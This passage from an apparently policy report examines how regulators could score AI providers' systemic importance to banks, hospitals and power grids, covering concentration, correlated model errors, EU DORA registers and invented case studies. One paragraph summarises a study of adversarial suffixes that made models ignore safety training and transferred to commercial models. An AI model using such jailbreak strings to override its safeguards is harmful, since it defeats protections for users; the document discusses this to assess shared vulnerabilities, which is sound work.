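The HHI is 4,200 in both cases. A provider might need both clouds because it keeps customers' accounts on one and runs the model on the other. It could run on either only if each had enough spare chips to take the whole load, and those chips would cost money every day but rarely be needed. A regulator can learn much more from the share of a sector's critical functions that would stop if a cloud failed than from that cloud's market share.

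Companies that compete in AI models can also be supplier and customer at a lower layer of the supply chain, as SpaceX and Anthropic are. A concentration index of model developers would count them as two independent firms.

Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's leading AI chips as well as the ones that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so an HHI for manufacturing them would be close to 10,000. But if TSMC stopped production tomorrow, every chip already in a data centre would keep working, and hospitals would notice nothing at first. Over the following months, providers would run short of capacity and be unable to replace broken machines. Any list that gave TSMC and a cloud company the same score because of their market shares would ignore that users would have months to react to a halt in chip production but only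 seconds to react to a cloud outage.

The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that AI is deepening links across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". Contracts identify common providers, at least in principle, but often don't identify the technologies that firms have in common.

### Models that err alike

Several providers can behave like one if their models make errors on the same cases. This is called correlated failure, and it can affect a bank even when its contracts look fully diversified.

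Take a bank that has one model screen payments and a second model, from a different developer, check the first one's decisions. Each is wrong on 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If their errors are correlated, the general formula is:

Both wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each model's error rate and r is the correlation, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the models always fail together. With r at 0.5, the chance that both models fail is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.02625, or about 2.6%. Out of 10,000 payments, roughly 263 errors get past both models, compared with 25 if the errors were unrelated. The checker catches fewer than half of the first model's mistakes, not the 95% the bank expected.

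The same idea extends to a market. In the market with an HHI of 3,000, suppose every pair of developers has errors that correlate at 0.5. Each pair of firms now adds half of what it would add if the two were a single firm:

3,000 + 0.5 × (10,000 − 3,000) = 6,500

Investors use this arithmetic to work out how far the shares in a portfolio will rise and fall together. No authority measures AI markets this way, and the 0.5 is invented. If 0.5 were right, though, four developers would offer about as much protection against wrong answers as one and a half independent ones.

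Developers are likely to end up with similar models because they train on much of the same web text, build on the same basic design and tune their models towards the same public tests. Some also train new models partly on the output of older ones, including other companies' models.

The strongest measurement so far is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, which compares the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards of test questions and on a task matching CVs to jobs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. Errors were more alike between models from the same company or with the same design. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors,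 even when they came from different companies. An operator that buys its main model and its backup from two leading companies therefore gets less protection than if their errors were independent.

The 60% figure applies only to cases where both models are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it is not the r in the formula. It may also be too high, because exam answer keys sometimes contain mistakes, and two models that both give the right answer to such a question will appear to share an error. The figure doesn't carry over directly to a hospital or a bank, where there may be no fixed set of wrong answers to choose from.

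Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so their measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They found that models' mistakes have been growing more similar as the models improve. Both studies looked at models older than those now in use, and if the trend has held, today's leading models make more similar mistakes than the ones tested.

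In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program from one specification. They ran each version on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some parts of the problem were harder, and different people made mistakes in the same places. Models trained by different companies could share errors for the same reason, even if the companies used no common data.

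Attackers can exploit a shared weakness deliberately. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of characters that would make small open models ignore their safety training, then tried them on commercial models whose internals they couldn't access. The strings worked in about two-thirds of attempts on Google's PaLM 2 and about 2% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude 2. Developers have changed their defences many times since then, but the result still shows that the same attack can work on different companies' models, though not equally well.

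An operator can switch between similar models in an outage with fewer changes, but those models are more likely to share a flaw that an attacker has found. An operator that keeps a single standby model therefore needs to decide whether it is preparing for an outage or for an attack on a shared flaw.

Correlated errors are also hard to notice. The Consortium's June minutes distinguish fast contagion, which follows a provider's outage within minutes, from a slower kind, in which similar errors build up across firms and may become visible only when somebody compares them. A bank whose model wrongly rejects a certain type of customer sees a handful of complaints, but has no way of knowing that eleven other banks, using three other developers' models, are rejecting the same people.

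### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many organisations making decisions with the same algorithm or very similar ones. The risk resembles that of farmers who all plant the same crop variety and can lose everything to one disease. In finance, Cecchetti and colleagues expect widespread use of similar models to lead to correlated exposures and amplify market reactions.

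Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each ranks them using either a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate, human judges. If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the firm that picks second has no new information about the remaining applicants. If they use separate judges, the second firm may spot a good applicant whom the first one missed. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in some cases each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but the two would hire better people overall if neither used it.

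For critical infrastructure, the bigger concern is the size of the worst event. Suppose ten banks can either all use the best fraud-screening model on the market, which misses 4% of criminals' schemes, or each use a different, slightly worse model that misses 6%.

| | Ten banks, one model | Ten banks, ten independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of schemes that beat a given bank | 4% | 6% |
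| Schemes that beat at least five of the ten banks | 1 in 25 | About 1 in 6,600 |

No single bank has a reason to choose the worse model, because doing so would raise its own losses by half while the benefit of variety would go to the whole system. The Basel Committee gives the same gap between private and public interest as a reason for making large banks hold extra capital.

The figures in the second column hold only if the models err independently. If the ten weaker models all missed the same schemes, 6% of schemes would get past every bank, and using different models would have cost money without any benefit. The findings on correlated errors therefore weaken the case for spreading business among developers as a protection against wrong answers, though it still protects against outages.

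Systems that share a model don't always share its errors, however. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that systems sharing training data reliably failed the same individuals. The results were mixed for systems built on a shared general-purpose model, and depended a good deal on how the builders had adapted the model to each task. Two banks that use Larkfield's model with different instructions, data and rules for when a person steps in may fail on different cases. A regulator would have to test whether they do, because neither bank can tell from its own results.

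### One strong provider or many weak ones

A concentrated market may still be safer than a fragmented one. A large AI provider can afford a full-time security team, sees attacks on thousands of customers and can fix a flaw for all of them at once, while a small developer may have no one on duty when an attack is detected. Supervisors can also examine one firm more thoroughly than ten.

Suppose 100 hospitals can either all use one provider that has a 1% chance of a serious compromise each year, or divide themselves among ten providers that each have a 5% chance. The expected number of hospitals hit each year is one with the single provider and five with the ten. With ten providers, there is also a 40% chance that at least one is compromised in any given year. On these numbers the single provider looks much better.

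The trouble is that with the single provider all 100 hospitals go down on the same day, once a century on average. Whether that is worse depends on how quickly the harm grows with the number of hospitals affected. Leaving aside the small chance of two compromises in the same year, the expected annual harm is:

One provider: 1% × harm from losing 100 hospitals

Ten providers: 10 × 5% × harm from losing 10 hospitals

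The single provider is the better choice as long as losing 100 hospitals at once does less than 50 times the harm of losing ten. If harm rose in proportion to the number of hospitals, losing 100 would do only ten times the harm, and the single provider would clearly be better. But when ten hospitals are in trouble, the other 90 can take their emergency patients, which is impossible when all 100 are in trouble. If losing ten costs £5 million with that help, the single provider becomes the worse choice once losing all 100 costs more than £250 million.

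Neither probability is fixed. Attackers may put more effort into a provider that everyone uses, which would raise the 1%. Ten small providers may also all depend on one cloud or one free software library, as thousands of firms depended on LiteLLM. They can then all fail at the same time, affecting as many customers as a failure of the large provider, while still having the weaker defences of small firms.

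The comparison also varies by sector. Banks pay one another all day, so harm probably rises steeply with the number of banks affected, and the argument for variety is strong. Water companies mostly run separate networks, so if a model stops working at ten of them, an eleventh is no worse off. A single well-defended provider may suit them better, provided that they don't all need the same emergency engineers.

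## The data a score would need and who holds them

Updates from Larkfield, the fictional developer, reach 750 functions at banks and hospitals, but no single organisation could count them. Larkfield's customer list contains only the 200 banks that buy from it directly and the vendor of the patient-records software. The vendor knows its 150 hospitals, and the cloud company knows the 400 banks that use its copy of the model. Only the banks and hospitals know whether losing the model would stop something important.

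| Criterion | Data needed | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnectedness (outage) | Critical functions that need the model's live service | Operators know the functions, and vendors know the model |
| Interconnectedness (compromise) | How fast updates spread, and whether anyone checks the output | AI providers and clouds know the speed, and operators know the checks |
| Substitutability | Longest tolerable interruption, and time needed to switch | Operators |
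| Substitutability | Rivals' spare capacity | AI providers and clouds |
| Concentration | Each provider's share of a sector's dependent functions | Nobody, until someone combines all the lists |
| Concentration (shared suppliers) | Clouds and chips that each provider runs on | AI providers and clouds |
| Concentration (similar errors) | Different models' answers to the same test cases | Nobody, though a regulator could run the tests |

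### The EU's registers of contracts

The closest thing to a combined list is the register of information that each EU financial firm must keep under DORA. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out its 15 linked tables. For a critical function that depends on an outside technology service, a bank records, among other things:

| Field | What the bank enters |
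|---|---|
| How quickly the function must recover | A number of hours |
| How much the function relies on the service | One of four levels, up to "full reliance" |
| How hard the supplier would be to replace | One of four levels, up to "not substitutable" |
| Whether the bank has an exit plan | Yes or no |
| Whether it has identified an alternative supplier | Yes, no or not assessed |
| Notice the supplier must give to end the contract | A number of days |
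| The supplier's own suppliers | A rank for each: 1 for the direct supplier, 2 for its subcontractor, and so on |

The ranks could reveal a fourth party such as Larkfield behind a cloud company. But a bank lists subcontractors mainly where they support a critical function and their disruption would harm the security or continuity of the service. If the cloud company runs its own copy of Larkfield's model, an outage at Larkfield would not interrupt the service, so a bank might reasonably leave Larkfield out, even though the bank receives Larkfield's updates.

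The register also has no field for a model's name or version. Each service must be recorded as one of 19 types, such as data analysis or software licensing, and none is specific to AI. If a bank buys both storage and a model from Google, a supervisor can see that the bank depends on Google but may not be able to tell which service its fraud team uses. A bank that downloads an open-weight model for free may have no contract to record.

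Each bank decides how to divide its work into functions. One might enter "payments" as a single function, while another enters card payments, transfers and fraud screening separately. Adding up functions across banks would then count the second bank three times, so counting banks with at least one dependent critical function is safer. Each bank also defines "highly complex" to replace for itself, although the EU test that Larkfield failed depends on those answers.

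Judging substitutability, in the sense of whether a function could be restored in time, requires knowing both the deadline for restoring it and how long a switch to another supplier would take. The register records the deadline but not the switching time. Naming the alternative supplier is optional, so supervisors may not find out if 600 banks all plan to move to the same one.

The first collections also had more basic faults. In a 2024 rehearsal with about 1,000 firms, only 6.5% of registers passed all 116 of the supervisors' data checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. An entry can pass and still be wrong, because the checks can detect a missing company code but not a wrong judgement about how easy it would be to leave a supplier.

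### Incident reports

EU financial firms must also report major technology incidents. They send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours and a final one within a month after that. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025, of which 29% began with a failure at a third party.

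These reports can reveal dependencies that nobody had thought to list. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, the big banks' data centres kept running on generators, but customers had no internet connection and card terminals ran out of battery. Those problems would have been hard to predict from a register of the banks' suppliers.

The number of incident reports is a poor measure of a supplier's importance because many small banks can share one supplier and each reports the same failure separately. The published figures are anonymous, so outsiders can't trace incidents to a particular supplier. The European Supervisory Authorities plan to link the reports to the contract registers, which would let supervisors trace them.

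The data also need cleaning. The analysis left out about 15% of the year's incidents because their final reports hadn't arrived by February 2026, and some firms had entered dates where the form asked for sums of money.

Incident reports would at first omit a silent compromise, because the reporting clock starts when a firm becomes aware of an incident. In the Larkfield example, nobody was aware for thirty days. The reports also cover only failures that have happened, so a provider that has never failed would have no entries, however many banks rely on it.

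### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes indicators for tracking banks' dependence on AI suppliers. Several match the criteria for a score closely:

- for criticality, registers of the critical AI services that firms use
- for concentration, the number of critical services that rest on one provider or on closely connected ones
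- for substitutability, the time and cost of switching, and the number of competitive alternatives
- for systemic importance, the share of the financial sector's assets held by firms whose critical operations use outside AI.

The board also asked its members what they collect now, and 28 authorities and other bodies replied. Fewer than half gather data every year, and none more often. Most rely on surveys, which are often voluntary and generally don't include the AI providers. A few authorities ask about critical uses, but they tend to accept each firm's own rating, and the board found little sign that any had studied substitutability in depth.

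Even a simple share can mean different things in different firms' answers, because some firms that buy a model and then modify it call it a third-party model, while others call it their own. Many authorities prefer rules that don't single out a technology, which may help explain why the EU register has no AI category.

Authorities can get some figures more quickly from public sources. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks, and researchers count patents and job advertisements. These figures track how widely firms use AI, but they don't measure dependence on outside models. A firm that advertises for fifty AI engineers may depend on outside models less than one that advertises for none.

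Outages may be a better source of data. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found that trading volumes and the gap between buying and selling prices were associated with ChatGPT outages. A regulator could similarly ask hospitals which work slowed down after every long outage. Their answers would measure actual dependence, but only for outages as long as those that have already happened.

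### Outside finance

Regulators of power, water and hospitals mostly have nothing like the DORA register. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, a water company gives the authorities its name, contact details, sector and internet addresses. It must manage the security of its supply chain, but it doesn't have to file a list of suppliers. The reliability standards for the North American power grid require utilities to plan for risks from the suppliers of their more important control systems. Auditors check the plans, but nobody combines the supplier information across utilities.

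American water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to their computer systems, every five years and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so. A 2002 law required them to send the agency the assessment itself, but Congress dropped that requirement in 2018. The agency therefore no longer holds a collection of assessments that would have been very useful to an attacker, but it also can't use them to find out how many water systems share a supplier.

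The scoring method used for banks could not work with the data available on AI providers. It relies on a compulsory return with common definitions and published totals, and many of the figures come from audited accounts. For AI providers, EU finance has a compulsory return, but it lacks common definitions for the most important answers. Most other sectors have no return.

A health ministry could calculate the share of its hospitals that depend on an AI provider without knowing the provider's share of the AI market. It knows how many hospitals it has, but not how many of them depend on the provider.

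### When a hospital's software vendor changes its model

Suppose the vendor of the patient-records software moves its summaries from Larkfield to a rival developer, Thornbury, on 1 March 2027. Doctors see the same screen, and the hospitals' contracts don't change. The vendor might send requests directly to Thornbury's servers or get Thornbury's model through the cloud company that already hosts the rest of its software.

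| Record | Change recorded if the vendor uses Thornbury's servers | Change recorded if it uses the cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own settings | 1 March | 1 March |
| Larkfield's customer list | 1 March, as one lost customer | 1 March, as one lost customer |
| Thornbury's customer list | 1 March, as one new customer | Perhaps never, except as higher sales through the cloud |
| Hospitals' data-protection files | Often about a month earlier | Probably only that Larkfield has gone |
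| Hospitals' lists of contracts | Never | Never |
| DORA register of an insurer that uses the same software for a critical function | In supervisors' hands by spring 2028 | Spring 2028, if the insurer lists Thornbury at all |

European data-protection law provides the only early warning. A company that handles personal data for a hospital must tell the hospital before bringing in another company to handle the data. The hospital therefore gets a notice if Thornbury's servers will receive patients' notes, but usually not if the cloud company runs the model and Thornbury never sees the notes, because no new company is handling the data. The notice also goes to privacy staff, who may have no reason to tell the people who plan for outages.

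The insurer's entry takes so long because supervisors collect the registers once a year. In spring 2028, about 13 months after the switch, they receive the registers as they stood on 31 December 2027.

Nobody has to tell a health regulator about the change unless the summary tool counts as a medical device and the new model is a big enough change to need a fresh review. If the regulator had made its own list of dependencies in December 2026, the list would still show 750 functions for Larkfield, when the true number was 600, and would leave out 150 of Thornbury's. If an attacker corrupted Thornbury's model in June, the regulator would have no reason to warn the hospitals that use it for those 150 functions.

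A new version of the same model is even harder to spot. If Thornbury replaces version 3 with version 4, no company joins or leaves the chain, and in most cases only Thornbury and perhaps the vendor would have a record of the change.

### Secrecy and security

A vendor may not want competitors to know which model it uses, or customers to realise that they could buy the same model directly for less. An AI provider's spare capacity is even more sensitive, because a rival could use it to work out how fast the provider is growing and how much room it has to cut prices.

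Regulators usually protect firms' data by collecting it in confidential returns and publishing only totals. Totals hide individual figures only when many firms report. If only two AI providers serve a country's power companies, each can subtract its own figure from the published total to get the other's. The regulator would have to withhold such totals, so outsiders couldn't recalculate the scores as they can for banks.

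A complete record of which operators depend on which AI providers would also help attackers choose targets. Some of this information is already public because vendors advertise their customers and many publish the names of the companies that process data for them. The record would become more dangerous by adding which hospitals have no fallback. A regulator could reduce the risk by having each sector's own authority keep the detailed responses and send only totals to a central body, or by storing operators' names separately from their answers.

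The regulator could also survey only a sample of operators. Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals, and 30 of a random sample of 200 use Larkfield for a critical function. The best estimate of Larkfield's share is 15%, and the true share is very probably between 11% and 19%. That is precise enough to tell a major supplier from a minor one, and the regulator never holds details of the other 800 hospitals. But sampling doesn't suit a sector with only a dozen operators, such as clearing houses, and the regulator couldn't use a sample to warn every affected hospital during an emergency.

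### Firms that report strategically

Banks have an incentive to look smaller at the end of the year, and AI providers would have similar incentives all year round. A provider that expects designation to bring inspections and costs would understate its importance, while one that wants to be designated could exaggerate it. Business Quarter's account of AI companies' interest in DORA oversight suggests that some may want designation.

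Neither needs to lie if the definitions are loose. Suppose Thornbury can handle 100 units of work at once, and its load averages 55 but reaches 85 in the busiest hour of the week. It could truthfully report spare capacity of 45 or 15. If Larkfield failed at nine on a Monday morning, 15 would be much closer to what its customers could use. Thornbury might also count the chips it uses to train new models, which it could choose to divert to customers in a crisis. The form would have to specify the busiest hour and list training chips separately.

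A regulator can also compare two firms' reports of the same supply relationship. Tax authorities do this with value-added tax, where the buyer's refund claim should match the seller's declaration. If 40 hospitals report using Thornbury's model through a vendor that reports supplying it to only 25, at least one report is wrong. The comparison helps because hospitals and vendors have different reasons to distort their answers, but both might be wrong if the vendor is the hospital's only source.

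Random spot checks would catch errors that a comparison misses. If 10% of 2,000 operators' returns are seriously wrong, checking 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. But each operator would face only a 2.5% chance of being checked, so if random checks were the only deterrent, the penalty for a deliberate false answer would have to be at least 40 times what the operator gains from it. There are few enough major AI providers that inspectors could check all of them every year.

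Regulators already have some powers to do this. DORA's overseers can demand information from designated suppliers and inspect them, and in January 2026 EU and UK financial authorities signed an agreement to cooperate on overseeing these suppliers. Neither arrangement lets regulators question a hospital's software vendor or an undesignated developer.

### A short return

If an annual return took three months to arrive, as the DORA registers did, it would be between three and fifteen months old while in use. Asking every operator for a new one each month would cost too much. It would be cheaper to separate the answers that change slowly from those a vendor can change overnight, and to require the vendor to report a change within, say, five working days. One report from the records vendor would then update the data for all 150 hospitals.

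The Financial Stability Board supports keeping the form short. Its members suggested cutting surveys to a few high-value questions, and one authority credited simple questions for its very high response rate. Eight fields would cover most of what the three criteria need:

| Field | Who reports it | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and function, from the regulator's standard list | Operator | Yearly | A hospital, patient summaries |
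| Developer, model and version | Vendor | On change | Thornbury, version 3 |
| Companies in the chain, and whose machines run the model | Vendor | On change | Records vendor, then Thornbury's servers |
| Longest tolerable interruption | Operator | Yearly | 24 hours |
| What the model can do unaided, and who checks its output | Operator | Yearly | Advises only, and doctors can open the notes |
| How updates arrive | Vendor | On change | Automatically, on the day of release |
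| Fallback, date of its last test and time it took | Operator | Yearly | Staff read the notes, tested in May, 20 minutes |
| Spare capacity in the busiest hour of the week | AI provider | Monthly | 15% |

When an operator buys directly from a developer or cloud company, that company would fill in the vendor's fields. An operator that runs a downloaded model would fill them in itself.

The template leaves out financial data, so it is of little use for assessing insolvency risk, which a regulator could study from accounts and loan agreements. It also doesn't measure whether different companies' models make the same mistakes, because no company could answer that about its rivals. If the regulator knew which models a sector uses, it would at least know which ones to test for shared mistakes.

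## A trial score for AI providers

Nobody has the data for a real score yet, but invented figures are enough to test the arithmetic. The simplest starting point is the bank formula, which takes each firm's share of the sample's total and multiplies it by 10,000. Suppose ten AI providers serve a country's critical infrastructure, with these invented market shares:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
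|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 30% | 22% | 14% | 11% | 8% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Score | 3,000 | 2,200 | 1,400 | 1,100 | 800 | 500 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |

The ten scores add up to 10,000, so the average is 1,000. The eighth-largest provider has only 3% of the market but scores 300. A bank with that score would be in the second bucket, alongside Barclays and Goldman Sachs. Nine of the ten providers meet the cutoff of 130.

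A regulator could raise the cutoff to 1,000, the equivalent of the 130 used for banks, which is close to their average score. This would select the top four providers, but the main problem would remain. Shares of a small sample measure the providers' relative size, not how much harm a failure would do. If operators used AI for 5% of their critical functions in 2027 and 50% in 2030, and the providers' shares stayed the same, every score would be identical in both years, although a failure of the leading provider would affect ten times as many functions.

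The Basel Committee notes that a bank alone in the sample would score 10,000 before the cap on substitutability. By the same method, an AI provider with no rivals would score 10,000 even if its only customers were three village doctors' surgeries. The bank score avoids this problem because its sample is large and covers most of an industry that every economy already depends on.

### Averaging against multiplying

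An absolute measure starts from the work that critical infrastructure does. Take an invented country with 1,000 critical functions. For each provider, the regulator needs two figures:

- reach, the share of all 1,000 functions that need the provider's live service
- the stuck share, the share of those dependent functions that operators could not move elsewhere in time.

| Provider (invented) | Reach | Stuck share | Average of the two | Product |
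|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 35 | 12% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 22.5 | 5% |
| C | 12% | 60% | 36 | 7.2% |
| D | 5% | 90% | 47.5 | 4.5% |

The average puts D first and A third. The product puts A first and D last.

Multiplying the number of critical functions a provider reaches by the share that are stuck gives the number that would stop if the provider went down. Provider A reaches 400 functions and 30% of them are stuck, so 120 would stop. Provider D reaches 50 and 90% are stuck, so 45 would stop. A government planning for a national emergency needs this figure.

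The average has no such meaning, because it adds a share of the country's functions to a share of one provider's customers. A provider with a single customer that can't leave would score about 50, and so would a provider that reached every function in the country but that every customer could replace immediately. An outage at either would do little harm. At best, the average picks out providers that are extreme on one measure and may deserve a closer look. The stuck share alone would be more useful to an operator choosing a supplier, since it is roughly the chance that the operator would be stranded if the supplier failed.

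Averaging works better for banks because the Basel substitutability indicators are shares of a total. A tiny bank can't score highly for custody, however much its few clients rely on it. The stuck share can be high even for a tiny provider, so it has to be multiplied by reach.

Multiplying averages can also mislead when the two figures rise together. Suppose that on quiet days A reaches 30% of functions and 10% of those are stuck, while on busy days it reaches 50% and half are stuck, because rivals have no spare capacity. If half of all days are busy, A's averages are still 40% and 30%, and their product is still 12%. But 3% of functions would stop on a quiet day and 25% on a busy one, an average of 14%. Nagaraj and Lee warn about the same problem when they multiply the probability, severity and reach of a harmful action by an AI agent. An attack can raise all three at once, and in their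 illustrative simulation the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. A regulator should therefore measure both figures for the same bad day.

### Sector weights and cutoffs

So far every critical function has counted equally. Suppose the country has 500 critical functions in finance, 300 in health, 100 in power and 100 in water. If A failed, 90 functions would stop in finance and 30 in health. B's failure would stop 50 functions, all in finance. C's would stop 60 in health and 12 in water, and D's would stop 45, all in power.

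| Provider (invented) | Every function counts equally | Every sector counts equally | Worst-hit sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 7% | Finance, 18% |
| B | 5% | 2.5% | Finance, 10% |
| C | 7.2% | 8% | Health, 20% |
| D | 4.5% | 11.3% | Power, 45% |

With a cutoff of 10%, the first column selects only A, the second only D, and the third all four, even though the columns differ only in their weights.

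Real bank scores are sensitive in the same way. When the Basel Committee added trading volume to the substitutability category, Bank of America's surcharge rose to 2%, one large Chinese bank's surcharge fell, and another Chinese bank left the list, according to Risk.net's *New risk indicator ensnares BofA, benefits Chinese banks*.

Scoring a provider by its worst-hit sector is probably best for critical infrastructure, because working water pumps don't make up for a power cut. The weakness of this method is that a few operators can be a large percentage of a very small sector. For example, two operators are 17% of a sector with 12.

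The cutoff could then reflect how much disruption each sector can absorb. If hospitals can take one another's emergency patients until about 10% of them are in trouble, 10% is a sensible cutoff for hospitals. A country whose power grid can't cope with losing 5% of its control rooms needs a lower cutoff for power. Exercises and past emergencies can inform these limits, but somebody still has to choose them. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, reports that the Financial Stability Board also struggled to identify the point at which an AI service becomes systemically important.

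Errors in the data matter most near the threshold. If A's reach is between 35% and 45% and its stuck share is between 20% and 40%, their product could range from 7% to 18%.

### Four hard cases

Reach multiplied by the stuck share gives an *outage score*. Being able to switch providers doesn't help with a compromise until somebody notices it, so a regulator needs a separate *update score*. This is the share of a sector's critical functions that would receive a bad update, multiplied by the share of those that would act on the resulting wrong answers before anyone noticed. All the firms and figures below are invented.

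**The developer Larkfield sells mainly through other firms' clouds.** It sells directly to 200 of the EU's 5,000 banks, and another 400 use a copy that a cloud company runs. An outage at Larkfield affects only the 200 direct customers, of which 124 could not switch in time, so the outage score is 124 ÷ 5,000, or 2.5%. All 600 banks receive Larkfield's updates and let the model clear payments unaided, so the update score is 12%. If a government ordered Larkfield to disable every copy, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5, all 600 would lose the model. If the same share (62%) could not switch in time, critical functions would stop at 372 banks, for a withdrawal score of 7.4%.

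**A company that owns both cloud and model.** Halden's cloud supports critical functions at 1,500 banks, including the 400 that use Larkfield's model there. Halden also develops a model, which 500 banks use, 400 of them already among the 1,500. Counting each bank once gives 1,600, or 32% of all banks. Adding 1,500 and 500 would count 400 banks twice and give 40%. Halden's model runs on the same machines as its other services, so a cloud failure would stop everything. If 80% of the 1,600 banks could not move in time, Halden's outage score would be 26%. A bad update to its model would reach only 500 banks, for an update score of 10%.

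Halden needs a score for each service as well as one for the group. The group is the right unit for assessing insolvency or withdrawal, since one owner controls both services. Bank regulators already work at two levels. The Basel Committee scores the whole banking group, but a country that hosts one of the group's subsidiaries can also apply the extra capital requirement to that subsidiary.

**A developer of downloadable models.** Orrin publishes an open-weight model, and 700 banks run it on their own machines for critical functions. Orrin's outage score is zero because every copy would keep working if the company closed. If someone tampered with a new version and 200 banks installed it before anyone noticed, the update score would be 4%. It could rise to 14% if the tampering stayed hidden until all 700 had installed it. Orrin may not know who its users are, so a regulator might learn more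 from the operator of the website that distributes the file, who can see the downloads and could warn users or remove a bad version.

**A specialist inside electricity control rooms.** Fenwick's model summarises alarms for 60 of the 100 largest power and water control rooms in its country. If it stopped, staff would read the raw alarms and perhaps three control rooms would struggle, so the outage score is 3%. If staff in half of the 60 rely on the summaries without checking the alarms, a bad update could mislead 30 control rooms, so the update score is 30%. Those 30 would be only 0.3% of the country's 10,000 critical functions, so Fenwick would go unnoticed if the score were measured against all of them.

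Small firms can be systemically important. Brookings' *The tech industry needs regulation for its systemically important companies* quotes a report's observation that financial companies of systemic significance "need not be massive". *Systemically Important Technology*, a law article by Kevin Werbach and David Zaring of the Wharton School, gives the example of Zoom, which had about 4,400 employees at the start of 2021, when much of the world's office work and schooling depended on it.

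| Provider (invented) | Sector | Outage score | Update score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | Banks | 2.5% | 12% | 7.2% |
| Halden | Banks | 26% | 10% | 18% |
| Orrin | Banks | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Fenwick | Control rooms | 3% | 30% | 16.5% |

With a cutoff of 10%, averaging the two scores would exclude Larkfield, although a bad update from it could reach one bank in eight. It would be better to designate a provider if either score passes the cutoff, which selects Larkfield, Halden and Fenwick. The table does not rank the providers, because 30% of control rooms and 26% of banks are not comparable amounts of harm.

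Orrin's low score may also be misleading. If Fenwick had built its product on Orrin's model, a tampered file could reach the control rooms through Fenwick, and a score based only on banks would not reflect that risk.

### Published proposals

Proposals to borrow from bank regulation are older than today's AI models. Oxford Law Blogs (2017) summarised a paper that proposed criteria for a "Critical Service Provider" among technology companies, including size and involvement in several industries. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Oxford Internet Institute published a similar argument by Nikita Aggarwal for regulating platforms such as Facebook as "systemically important technological institutions".

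Werbach and Zaring's *Systemically Important Technology* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022) developed the idea furthest. It proposed that the US Congress create a category of "Systemically Important Network Institutions". A council of regulators, including the Federal Reserve and CISA, would pick the firms by size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and other factors. The likely candidates were the dominant providers of cloud computing, communications, networks and business software. The proposal predates ChatGPT and did not list AI developers, though its factors would apply to them.

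Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek extended the analogy to AI in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). They suggested that developers disclose more as the market becomes more concentrated and the risks grow, starting with facts such as a model's size, training data and test results. Those disclosures would help a regulator judge how good a model is, but they wouldn't identify who depends on it.

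In the blog post *Are AI Companies Too Big to Fail?*, Zhang used 2025 figures to test AI companies against three criteria. She found them large and closely tied to one another through investments and contracts, but judged that they didn't yet perform a critical function. Her evidence on size is mostly stock market values and contributions to economic growth, and the big chip and cloud companies dominate it. Those figures are relevant to what a crash in AI shares would do to pensions. A ranking based on them would put the chipmaker Nvidia near the top and leave out Fenwick.

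Nagaraj and Lee argue that existing rules fit. They claim that a model shared by many financial firms "exactly" meets the criteria for designating a critical supplier, which are materiality, substitutability and concentration. Their claim is too strong, because Larkfield fails the EU's replacement test.

Most of these proposals list criteria without weights or cutoffs. Such a list is easy to agree on because it doesn't settle whether A or D ranks first. Leytes came closer to a working score by ranking simulated vendors, but the outcomes came from the simulation's own assumptions.

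### Scores, thresholds and case-by-case judgement

The EU's thresholds already contain a version of this multiplication. Larkfield scores 6% on the replacement test in the European Commission's regulation, which is its reach (12% of banks) multiplied by the 50% of those banks that would find it very hard to leave. The EU figure differs from the outage score mainly because it counts firms instead of functions and sets no deadline for switching.

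The four hard cases come out differently under each design:

| Provider (invented) | Trial score, either measure at 10% | DORA-style thresholds | Case-by-case judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | Designated | Not designated | Arguable, because its customers hold 45% of bank assets |
| Halden | Designated | Probably designated | Probably designated |
| Orrin | Not designated | Probably not, since downloads may involve no service contract | Possible, if the authority worries about tampering |
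| Fenwick | Designated | Outside DORA, which covers only finance | Possible, if the authority has heard of it |

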